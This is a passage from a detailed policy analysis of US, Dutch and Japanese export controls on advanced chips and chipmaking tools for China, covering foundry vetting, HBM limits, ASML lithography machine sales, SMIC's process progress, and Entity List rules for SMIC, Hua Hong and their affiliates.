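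2. BIS has not approved the designer, and a company with headquarters in China cannot be an authorised one. TSMC has to look at the transistor count.
3. The die measures 300 mm². TSMC's 7 nm process fits at most about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the die has no more than 300 × 91 million, or 27.3 billion.
4. If TSMC or an approved packager puts one die in each package, the total is below 30 billion and TSMC has overcome the presumption. The ordinary limits on TPP and performance density still apply.
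5. If each package holds two dies, the maximum is 54.6 billion. TSMC must show that the actual number is below 30 billion or get a licence.
6. If the customer wants its wafers sent to a packager that BIS has not approved, the presumption stands however small the die is.

The Sophgo order would probably have failed this test. If its 665 mm² die had the same transistor density as Nvidia's A100, it held about 44 billion transistors, which is below the 2023 warning line of 50 billion but well above 30 billion. TSMC would have needed a licence even if it didn't know whose design it was.

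The reporting duty applies to authorised designers, which BIS has not yet vetted. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, the foundry must complete a customer-vetting form and report to BIS every quarter on its business with these designers. A foundry sees only its own orders, but BIS can compare reports from several foundries and check them against intelligence that no company has.

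### The extended deadline and the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant automatic authorisation for designers in Taiwan and allied countries to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, they would have had to apply for approved status, and would have lost their authorisation if BIS had not approved them within 180 days of applying. Days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. A company that applies on the last day can remain authorised until about the end of June 2027. BIS said applicants and its officials needed more time, and estimated that the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers.

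Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who once ran export administration at BIS, told S&P Global (2026) that the extension preserved the status quo for allied designers. Others took it as a tacit admission that the agency had fallen behind. At a hearing that month, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include the major chip companies, supported a $215 million increase in BIS's budget. Staffing matters because the rule requires BIS to decide which companies to approve instead of which shipments. If BIS cannot process the applications, it must either leave unvetted designers authorised or hold up orders from legitimate ones.

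The presumption's reach has also narrowed. BIS wrote the foundry rule to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). After that, the presumption mattered in practice only for places where AI chips already needed a licence, chiefly China.

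The rule of November 2026 added five countries to those places and made the presumption harder to overcome. Designers that are neither approved nor authorised had relied on transistor counts. Morrison Foerster explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed their options, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS says the change gives it oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. It reports that foundries had used approved packagers as a fast track for such foreign orders, and that South Koreans worry the near-closure of this route will hurt Samsung's foundry business and the country's packagers.

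TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers, which must now prove that their chips comply. According to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, the pause affects nodes including 16 and 14 nm, which are about a decade old, and threatens supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Many of these chips are far below the AI limits. The XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes for China's Xiaomi on a 3 nm process, has 19 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 rule, a transistor count by an approved packager was enough to clear a chip of that size.

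The pause may end once TSMC and its customers have gathered the evidence they need, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Unlike the original rule, a long pause would deprive TSMC of legal business and give Chinese designers of phone and car chips a reason to move their orders to SMIC. The transistor count had let BIS screen for AI chips without cutting off the rest of the Chinese chip industry. BIS gave up some of that precision when it restricted the count's use to make shell companies less useful.

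### Memory as a second checkpoint

A smuggled processor die still needs memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, the processor must read all 70 gigabytes to write each new piece of text for a single user. That takes about 0.018 seconds with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on Nvidia's H20, which delivers 4,000 GB/s, and 1.4 seconds with a standard desktop memory module, at about 50 GB/s. Developers can serve many users with each read, and graphics memory is faster than desktop memory, so a processor without HBM still has some use for AI. But it spends much of its time waiting for data, and a data centre needs many more processors to do the same work.

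In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted HBM itself. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) justifies the limit by citing the memory's role in advanced AI models and supercomputing, which have military uses. Sellers had to comply from 31 December. The rule covers the South Korean makers SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, because they use American technology in their fabs.

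The limit uses this measure:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the memory package or stack in mm²

Exporting HBM to China requires a licence if its bandwidth density exceeds 2 GB/s per mm². A typical stack of HBM2E, a generation that was already old by 2024, delivers 460 GB/s from about 110 mm², or 4.2 GB/s per mm². An ordinary desktop memory chip delivers around 0.1. BIS set the threshold to cover every HBM stack then in production but not ordinary memory. To get an HBM2E stack below it, a manufacturer would have to cut the bandwidth by more than half or more than double the area, and either change would remove much of the benefit of using HBM.

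The limit does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. The licence requirement then depends on the processor's own performance. This avoids a separate memory licence for every finished chip, but it also means a Chinese buyer could import a cheap, uncontrolled processor packaged with HBM, strip off the memory and use it for AI chips.

Chinese companies also had time to buy HBM before the December 2024 limit, since the press had been reporting since that summer that one was coming. In an April 2025 article on Huawei's CloudMatrix computing system, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung. The 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million processors, close to the 1.5 million that could be made from the estimated 3 million TSMC dies. The older HBM that TechInsights found in the 910C in 2025 fits this account. Huawei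 could have bought that memory before the limit, so finding it in a Huawei chip does not show that anyone broke the rule.

When the stockpile runs out, Huawei will need Chinese HBM. CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, is the most likely supplier. It reportedly sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and other customers in late 2025 and planned to start mass production in 2026. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022, which suggests CXMT is about four years behind. CXMT was still absent from Counterpoint's HBM ranking for the second quarter of 2026. Huawei also announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would use HBM of its own design, but it didn't say who would manufacture it.

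Analysts disagree about whether processors or memory will hold Huawei back more. Fedasiuk and Torres name logic chips, memory and packaging as China's three bottlenecks and consider logic chips the most important. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months but forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to replace them by the end of the year. If that forecast was right, the HBM limit now constrains Huawei more than the foundry rule does. Keeping Huawei's designs out of TSMC would still matter, because TSMC can make better dies than SMIC at lower cost, but extra dies would be of limited value while Huawei is short of memory.

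### What a foundry can and cannot check

Foundries are attractive to regulators because there are so few of them. Duties to check customers, if placed on TSMC, Samsung and Intel, reach almost every designer outside China that wants an advanced chip. These companies also have little to gain from a suspicious order, while losing access to American tools would be ruinous. The Sophgo orders may have been worth about $500 million, spread over more than one year, which is well under 1% of TSMC's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion.

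The foundry also has physical evidence. It knows the node and the die size, and if it packages the chip, it knows what else is in the package. A customer's lie about performance doesn't change these facts, so the 2025 rule is better than asking designers to declare their chips' performance.

Ownership is much harder to verify. The rule exempts designers in Taiwan and allied countries from the transistor limit if they have no parent in China or another embargoed country. Foundries rely largely on company records and the customer's own statements to confirm this, so a Chinese company with a well-disguised front in one of those places could order a much larger die than one that gave a Shanghai address. The vetting form and quarterly reports make this riskier. Compulsory applications should add to the risk, but BIS has now postponed them until the end of 2026. A front company can also build a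 harmless record before it places the order that matters.

BIS could respond by requiring an individual licence for every advanced chip from a designer it has not approved. That would close most of the gap, but it would delay small firms and start-ups that have done nothing wrong. BIS would also need more officials, and it already has too few.

Chinese foundries are outside the system. TSMC complies with American rules because it wants to keep its access to American tools and customers. SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since 2020, has much less to lose by making chips for Huawei, and the Chinese government wants it to make them. TSMC's customer checks don't limit SMIC's output for Huawei, which depends on the machines in SMIC's own fabs.

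## Lithography machines: the ban on EUV and the sales of older machines

SMIC prints Huawei's processors mostly with lithography machines from ASML. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. But ASML has sold Chinese fabs hundreds of the older immersion DUV machines, and some fabs have learned to make 7 nm chips with them.

### How the two machines work

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a photomask onto a wafer coated with photoresist. The light changes the photoresist, a developer washes part of it away, and an etching tool transfers the remaining pattern to the layer below. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers.

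Engineers measure how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

Smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k depends on the mask, the lighting and the photoresist, and it is hard for fabs to get it as low as 0.28.

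DUV machines for advanced chips use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The best lenses reach a numerical aperture of 0.93 in air, which gives a minimum pitch of about 116 nm. A layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture to 1.35 and reduces the minimum pitch to 80 nm.

EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With the standard aperture of 0.33, the formula gives about 23 nm, although fabs leave more margin in practice. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) puts the price of an EUV machine at $150–400 million. Its figures for immersion machines work out at $55–80 million each.

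### Multi-patterning

A 7 nm chip has features at half the 80 nm pitch or less. Fabs can still print them with an immersion machine by building up one layer in several steps, a technique called multi-patterning.

One method splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, then prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The second set must line up very precisely with the first. If the lines are 20 nm wide and 20 nm apart, a 3 nm error leaves a gap of 17 nm on one side and 23 nm on the other.

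Another method needs only one exposure to make the lines. The fab prints temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each line, so the pitch halves. Repeating the process halves it again. The walls form closed loops, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires, and those cuts also have to be placed precisely.

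Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, and worked out how SMIC had printed it. Some of the middle wiring layers have a pitch of 80–82 nm, about the limit for a single exposure. Two finer layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with halving the printed pitch once. The transistor fins are about 32 nm apart, which SMIC could get by printing at 128 nm and halving the pitch twice. The finest wiring, at 32.5 nm, also needs two halvings.

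TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips, including Nvidia's A100, without EUV, so the technique is not unusual. But it becomes expensive as chip features get smaller. Each extra round of patterning adds lithography, deposition and etching steps, and each step can ruin some of the dies. If 40 extra steps each spoil 0.5% of the dies, the fab loses about 18% of them. AEI estimates that a Chinese fab needs 1.5 to 2 times as many hours per wafer on immersion machines as TSMC needs on its best EUV machines.

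### The Dutch, American and Japanese rules

CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) considered coordinated controls on both EUV and immersion machines. It argued that without foreign lithography and other advanced tools, Chinese fabs would eventually be limited to making 90 nm or older chips. That year, after talks with the first Trump administration, the Dutch government blocked only EUV.

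No one outside China has shown that the ban has been broken. Lutnick recently told ASML he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 it had made, including 26 decommissioned ones, and that none was in China. ASML transports the machines itself and monitors them online, so it can account for them in a way that no chip designer could account for its products.

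Immersion machines were harder to agree on. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers, but they do not make immersion machines. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an informal agreement in January 2023, and Japan and the Netherlands published their own rules later that year. "DUV" was too broad a category to ban because it includes much older machines. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* points out that Nikon sold the first DUV machine in 1988, for features of about 500 nm.

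The governments based the limit on overlay accuracy, which is how closely a machine can align a new pattern with one already printed on the same wafer. This was sensible because multi-patterning depends on it. The Dutch rule of September 2023 covered immersion machines accurate to 1.5 nm or better. That included ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, but the NXT:1980i, at about 1.6 nm, fell just outside it.

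In October 2023 BIS added machines with an accuracy between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to its export controls. For shipments to Chinese fabs making advanced chips, it set the de minimis threshold at 0%, which brought the Dutch machines under US rules. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own export licenses for both models.

| ASML machines | Overlay accuracy | Position for sales to China |
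|---|---|---|
| EUV | Not part of the test | Blocked since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | 1.5 nm or better | Blocked for the whole country |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Over 1.5 nm, up to 2.4 nm | Licence needed; blocked only for particular fabs |
| DUV machines that use no water | Not part of the test | Outside these limits |

The 1.5 nm limit does not cover every machine that can make 7 nm chips. ASML launched the 1980i in 2015, before any fab used EUV in mass production. SemiAnalysis considers the machine "perfectly capable" of 7 nm-class logic and reports that ASML could sell it even to some SMIC facilities.

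Delays between American controls and allied ones also helped Chinese buyers. SemiAnalysis found that Japan and the Netherlands often followed American controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies used the time to order years' worth of equipment.

### What ASML sold

ASML sold 70% of its immersion machines to Chinese buyers in 2024, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, a 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also found that a majority went to China. ASML's total sales to China that year were nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

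China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen to about 16% in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects about 20% for the full year. Part of the fall comes from higher sales elsewhere, since demand for AI chips has kept orders for ASML's most advanced machines high.

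The machines China has already bought will last for many years. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports that the country has 343 immersion machines, including 270 ASML machines that can make 7 nm processors. Many belong to memory makers. Dexter (2026), in *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы*, reports that the two largest, CXMT and YMTC, have bought enough ASML machines for the next three years.

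### How many chips the machines could make

AEI tried to work out how many advanced chips one year's purchases would allow. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and 70% of that is about 90. Most were versions of the NXT:1980i that can print 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine that never stopped would make about 2.4 million passes a year (275 × 24 × 365), and 90 machines would make about 217 million.

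The next step is to divide by the number of immersion passes each wafer needs, for which AEI gives no single figure. It says a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. Those layers alone would take 24 to 48 passes, and a fab can print many of the others on cheaper machines. AEI's estimate of "several million" wafers a year is consistent with 50 to 100 immersion passes per wafer.

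No fab runs its machines at full speed all year. They stop for maintenance, mask changes and test wafers, and they wait for other tools. Yield matters as well. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI. About 143 such dies fit on a wafer, and some of them will not work. The table shows how the result changes, with running time, passes and yield all assumed:

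| Running time | Passes per wafer | Yield | Wafers a year | Ascend 950s a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50% | 4.3 million | 155 million |
| 60% | 50 | 50% | 2.6 million | 93 million |
| 60% | 100 | 50% | 1.3 million | 47 million |
| 60% | 100 | 20% | 1.3 million | 19 million |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend processors of all types in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Even the figure in the most pessimistic row is more than twelve times the 2026 figure, and it counts only the machines China bought in 2024. AEI's estimate is therefore an upper limit on what lithography would allow, and Huawei's expected output is far below it.

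One reason is that most of these machines do other work. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the country's advanced output, under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. If the machines run 60% of the time, 45,000 wafers a month would take 19 to 37 machines, depending on the number of passes, and 100,000 would take 42 to 83. China already has 270 suitable machines, so it could probably reach the target without buying more, if their owners moved enough of them to advanced logic and could get the other tools.

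SMIC also uses most of its advanced capacity for phone processors, whose smaller dies give better yields. The Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 would need about 2.1 million dies. At a 20% yield, that would take 75,000 wafers over the year, or about 6,200 a month, so even Nikkei's lower figure may leave enough capacity for these chips.

Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that China's own HBM will be enough for only 240,000 Ascend processors in 2026. Huawei can reach 1.5 million because about half of them use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. A year earlier, SemiAnalysis predicted that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000.

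This weakens AEI's case that immersion machines are the most urgent gap, at least for now. However, memory makers also use immersion machines, so limiting sales to CXMT might hold back AI chips more than limiting sales to SMIC would. CXMT's three-year stock would delay the effect.

### SMIC's progress towards 5 nm

Without EUV, SMIC also struggles to improve each chip. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process would cost 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, a 20% yield would make each working SMIC die cost almost six times as much as TSMC's. But the cost estimate dates from March 2025, before outsiders could examine SMIC's newest process, N+3.

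TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, with features still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that went into production in 2020. By that measure, SMIC is five or six years behind TSMC. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about twice as many transistors in the same area.

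ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has estimated that China is 10 to 15 years behind and credited the EUV ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. His estimate looks too high if judged by density alone, but density leaves out cost, yield and power use. ASML also benefits if governments believe that the EUV ban is enough.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor to SMIC's N+3 process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. To get there, SMIC would have to shrink a wiring layer from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which would take two rounds of halving instead of one. They consider each of the changes needed plausible, but expect all of them together to take longer and cost more than the move to N+3.

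Epoch AI expects that by 2028 memory will matter less, as Chinese production grows, and the weakness of each chip will matter more. Stopping sales of older machines would mainly affect how many chips China can make, while the EUV ban affects how good they are. If Epoch AI is right, the EUV ban will become more important over the next few years.

### What would happen without ASML's engineers

China already has more immersion machines than its advanced logic fabs seem to need, so some advocates of tighter controls want to stop ASML from servicing them. Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* notes that the Dutch government still allows servicing in China. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to end that servicing.

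A fab's own staff do much of the daily upkeep, but ASML's engineers handle the more difficult work. They recalibrate the optics and the stage that carries the wafer, replace worn laser modules and the hood that holds the water in place, and trace faults with software that ASML does not share. Without this work, a machine would probably lose accuracy before it broke down. It might be too inaccurate for multi-patterning at 7 nm but still accurate enough for a 28 nm chip, so the most advanced production would suffer first.

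It is uncertain how soon China's fleet would degrade without maintenance from ASML. CNAS argues that it would degrade significantly within a year, because the machines need this maintenance about every six months. AEI gives the same interval, but it cites CNAS, which relied on one unnamed expert.

Chinese fabs would also have ways to cope. If advanced logic needs only a few dozen of the 270 suitable machines, SMIC could take parts from the others or replace a failing machine with a better one. American toolmakers stopped servicing China's advanced fabs in October 2022, and SMIC still brought N+3 into production three years later. That precedent is only partial, because lithography machines are more complex than etching or deposition machines and have fewer alternative suppliers.

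More worryingly, a service ban might help China learn to build the machines. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years in the field, argues that a ban would give Chinese engineers about 350 machines to service and take apart. Fabs now risk losing ASML's support if they let a Chinese toolmaker open up their machines, and a ban would remove that deterrent. The author thinks the most valuable gain would be the data the machines generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the fabs cannot currently see. One likely beneficiary is Shanghai Aishengna, which has reportedly begun producing its own immersion machines.

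CNAS expects a service ban to force China to divide its few skilled lithography engineers between repairing old machines and developing new ones. @lithos_graphein expects the repairs to teach those engineers how to develop new machines. Nobody has tested either prediction. Both could be right at different times, if production falls for a year or two and Chinese toolmakers gain later. A service ban is therefore most attractive to people who think the next few years of AI development will be decisive.

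### Controlling machines by what they can do

AEI proposes that governments license lithography machines according to their technical capability, regardless of the buyer or the intended use. BIS would set limits for features such as wavelength, aperture, overlay accuracy and the use of immersion. Sales anywhere in China of machines that can make near-frontier chips by multi-patterning would face a presumption of denial. AEI would apply the same limits to servicing.

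The existing rules already contain a capability test, although AEI presents its proposal as a break with rules based on declared use. But those rules have no country-wide ban on machines with an overlay accuracy between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. In practice, AEI's proposal would treat the NXT:1970i and 1980i much like the NXT:2000i.

The main argument for doing so is that officials can check a machine's specifications more easily than its use. A permitted machine in one building can process wafers for a restricted fab next door. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two Chinese fab buildings joined by a bridge that carried wafers between them. One was on the Entity List, and the other could import tools because it officially ran only older processes. Under AEI's proposal, BIS would not have to prove that wafers crossed the bridge or that ASML knew about it.

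A seller could respond to a capability limit by offering a machine slightly below it, as Nvidia did with its redesigned chips, and the buyer could improve the machine later. AEI reports that Chinese fabs have already upgraded machines after buying them. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that unlocks settings useful for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools to do this. A limit would have to reflect what a machine could do after an upgrade, which is harder to establish than the performance listed in ASML's specifications.

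The strongest objection is that the same machines make ordinary chips. Fabs use immersion lithography from about the 45 nm node downwards, including for 28 nm chips that go into cars and household electronics. Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban* calls DUV the "workhorse platform" of Chinese foundries. Pan and Cao's *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link* reports that when BIS extended its rules to the 1980i in 2023, analysts expected strict enforcement to slow the growth of China's older nodes.

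AEI replies that its limits would leave many DUV machines on sale. That is true of dry machines, but the 1980i is the main immersion machine that ASML can still sell in China, and a fab making 28 nm chips has few substitutes for it. If 7 nm production needs only a few dozen of 270 machines, a country-wide ban would mostly stop sales for work unrelated to advanced processors. ASML would lose much of that business, up to $9 billion in sales according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

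Supporters can answer that the surplus is the danger, because a fab can switch a machine from 28 nm chips to 7 nm chips without anyone's approval. Governments could soften the ban by licensing sales to fabs that make only ordinary chips, but officials would have to find out what each fab was making, which is the problem AEI wanted to avoid.

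## Named fabs or a whole country: tool sales to SMIC, Hua Hong and their affiliates

Officials can roughly tell from a lithography machine's specifications which chips it can make. Many other chipmaking tools are harder to classify, because an etching machine that works on 28 nm car chips may also work on 7 nm AI processors. The House Select Committee on the CCP calls such tools "node-agnostic". To keep them out of advanced production in China, a government can either name the fabs that may not buy them, as the United States has mostly done, or stop sales to the whole country.

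### SMIC's listing and its licences

In 2018 BIS put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, which McGuire says nearly put the company out of business. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 on much easier terms. Officials would presume denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below and consider everything else case by case.

Very few machines are uniquely required at 10 nm. EUV machines are the obvious example, and the Dutch government had already blocked them. Fabs also use most of the other tools in a 7 nm line to make older chips, so SMIC could apply for those tools under the easier policy.

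The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained licensing records for sales to SMIC and its affiliates from two toolmakers, which it did not name:

| Period | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to December 2024 | 196 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| January 2021 to September 2024 | 66 | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

BIS approved 149 of the 262 applications, or 57%, and denied 27. Counting only applications it approved or denied, the approval rate was 85%. The data did not specify the tools, and the committee thinks BIS very likely did not approve any advanced ones. But SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2023, and a company that lacks only a few special machines gains a lot from being able to buy the rest.

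In October 2022 the end-use rule stopped American firms from supplying even ordinary machines to SMIC's advanced fabs. Some other parts of the company still face looser restrictions, and McGuire names the Suzhou and Tianjin subsidiaries among those that can continue to receive equipment.

### The December 2024 rule

By 2024 the United States had a country-wide control on a few dozen kinds of tools used only in advanced production. For other tools, it relied on controls on particular fabs. According to McGuire, officials then discovered that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied firms were selling equipment to listed fabs without a licence. An American company barred from shipping a machine to a fab from California could sometimes ship one from a factory in Asia.

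BIS responded with the rule that also restricted HBM, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It contained two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools, one for each kind of control:

| | Country-wide rule | Named-fab rule |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made tools covered | Types already under country-wide control | A broader range, including some less advanced tools |
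| Buyers covered | Everyone in China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Companies that BIS marks with "footnote 5" on the Entity List |
| Link to the United States | American technology, software or equipment, including in making any chip inside the tool | The same |
| Exemption | Tools from 33 allied countries | The same |

The link to the United States is easy to establish because almost every complex machine contains a chip, and almost every chip factory uses American tools. McGuire says a toolmaker would have to remove American technology from its entire chip supply chain to escape the rules.

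The exemption for allied countries therefore largely determines which machines the rules cover. An American company's subsidiary that makes a deposition machine in Malaysia needs an American licence to send it to a footnote 5 fab. So does a South Korean company that makes one in South Korea, because South Korea is not exempt. Tokyo Electron, however, can make a comparable machine in Japan and sell it to the same fab under Japanese rules alone.

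Japan and the Netherlands have their own country-wide controls, which largely match the American ones. They restrict some advanced tools for certain Chinese fabs, but unlike the United States, neither bars its companies from selling ordinary tools to those fabs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in the rule that targeted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones, but it chose them to limit advanced production without seriously disrupting ordinary chip supplies. It also added eight "red flags", warning signs that a company has to investigate before shipping, to help sellers spot disguised buyers. A companion rule added fabs and Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List.

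### What the toolmakers sold

In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published the results of an 11-month investigation of the five leading toolmakers. All five supplied sales data for 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee assumed the figures were accurate and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of the companies' revenue rose from about 25% to 39% over the same period. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the Chinese total in 2024.

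The committee called a Chinese company "restricted" if it or its parent was on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that limits American investment, or on a Pentagon list of companies with military ties. The Treasury and Pentagon lists do not by themselves require an export licence, so some sales to "restricted" companies needed no permission.

Five restricted companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of every toolmaker. They were SMIC's Beijing unit, the flash memory maker YMTC, and three firms that the committee links to Huawei: SwaySure, PST and SiEn. BIS listed the last three only in December 2024, so most of the toolmakers' sales to them came before then.

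Two of the American toolmakers together earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from companies that were on a list by February 2025, but only 2% from companies already listed at the time of sale. About nine-tenths of those sales therefore came before the buyer was listed. For ASML and Tokyo Electron the figures were 19% and 9%, so about half of their sales to these companies came before the listing.

The committee's data on Lam Research suggest that one buyer can replace another. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that Lam moved business from listed fabs to newer ones doing the same work. Lam may only have filled the orders it received, which would have been legal but just as bad for the policy.

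Foreign companies sold much more to fabs that were already on a list:

| Toolmaker | 2024 sales to companies restricted at the time |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA combined | $0.79 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | $2.98 billion |

The American total had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the combined Dutch and Japanese total had more than tripled. The committee concluded that American controls had disadvantaged American firms while the fabs kept buying tools.

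This is true of some tools, but the comparison exaggerates how much business American firms lost to their rivals. ASML accounts for 71% of the Dutch and Japanese sales, and it mostly sells lithography machines, which no American company makes. Tokyo Electron is a better test because it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam. Its sales to restricted companies also grew in 2024, but their share of its Chinese revenue fell from 24.6% to 21.3%. Some of the tripling reflects China's general rush to buy tools.

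A named-buyer control thus seems to have two weaknesses. Allied companies can supply a listed fab, and any company can supply a fab that BIS has not listed yet. An agreement with Japan and the Netherlands would fix only the first.

### The letters on Hua Hong

Hua Hong is China's second-largest foundry and had long specialised in older chips. In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that Hua Hong's affiliate Huali was developing a 7 nm process and was not on the Entity List. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at its Shanghai plant, with help from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that Huawei backs.

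In April, the Commerce Department sent "is informed" letters to several toolmakers, believed to include Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, ordering them to stop some shipments to two Hua Hong sites. One was Fab 6, where Huali's website advertises 28 and 22 nm production. The other, Fab 8a, is not on the website and is apparently still under construction. *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says the toolmakers could lose billions of dollars in sales.

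A letter is the fastest way to control a named buyer, because BIS does not have to write a rule or publish its evidence. Here the government acted before large-scale production began. Huali planned capacity for only a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Huawei was reportedly planning to move some of its AI chip production there from SMIC.

But a letter binds only the company that receives it. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Hua Hong was not under trade sanctions. The foreign direct product rule for named fabs would therefore not apply to it, since that rule covers only companies marked for it on the Entity List. McGuire welcomed the letters but told Reuters that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments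 from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong might also replace the American tools with Japanese or Chinese ones.

### The affiliates rule

When BIS lists fabs one at a time, it has to keep adding new companies to the list. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branch offices, because they were legally part of it. It did not cover subsidiaries that were separate legal entities, or new companies registered by the same owner, unless BIS listed them too.

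The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) replaced this test with one that the Treasury Department has long used for financial sanctions. Any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies automatically faced the same restrictions. Sellers had to add up the stakes of all listed owners and trace ownership through intermediate companies.

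Suppose a toolmaker receives an order from a new fab. A listed chipmaker owns 30% of the fab and a listed investment company owns 20%. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers the fab. If the fab owns half of a subsidiary, the rule covers the subsidiary too, even though the listed companies indirectly own only 25% of it. When the owners face different licensing terms, the seller must follow the stricter ones.

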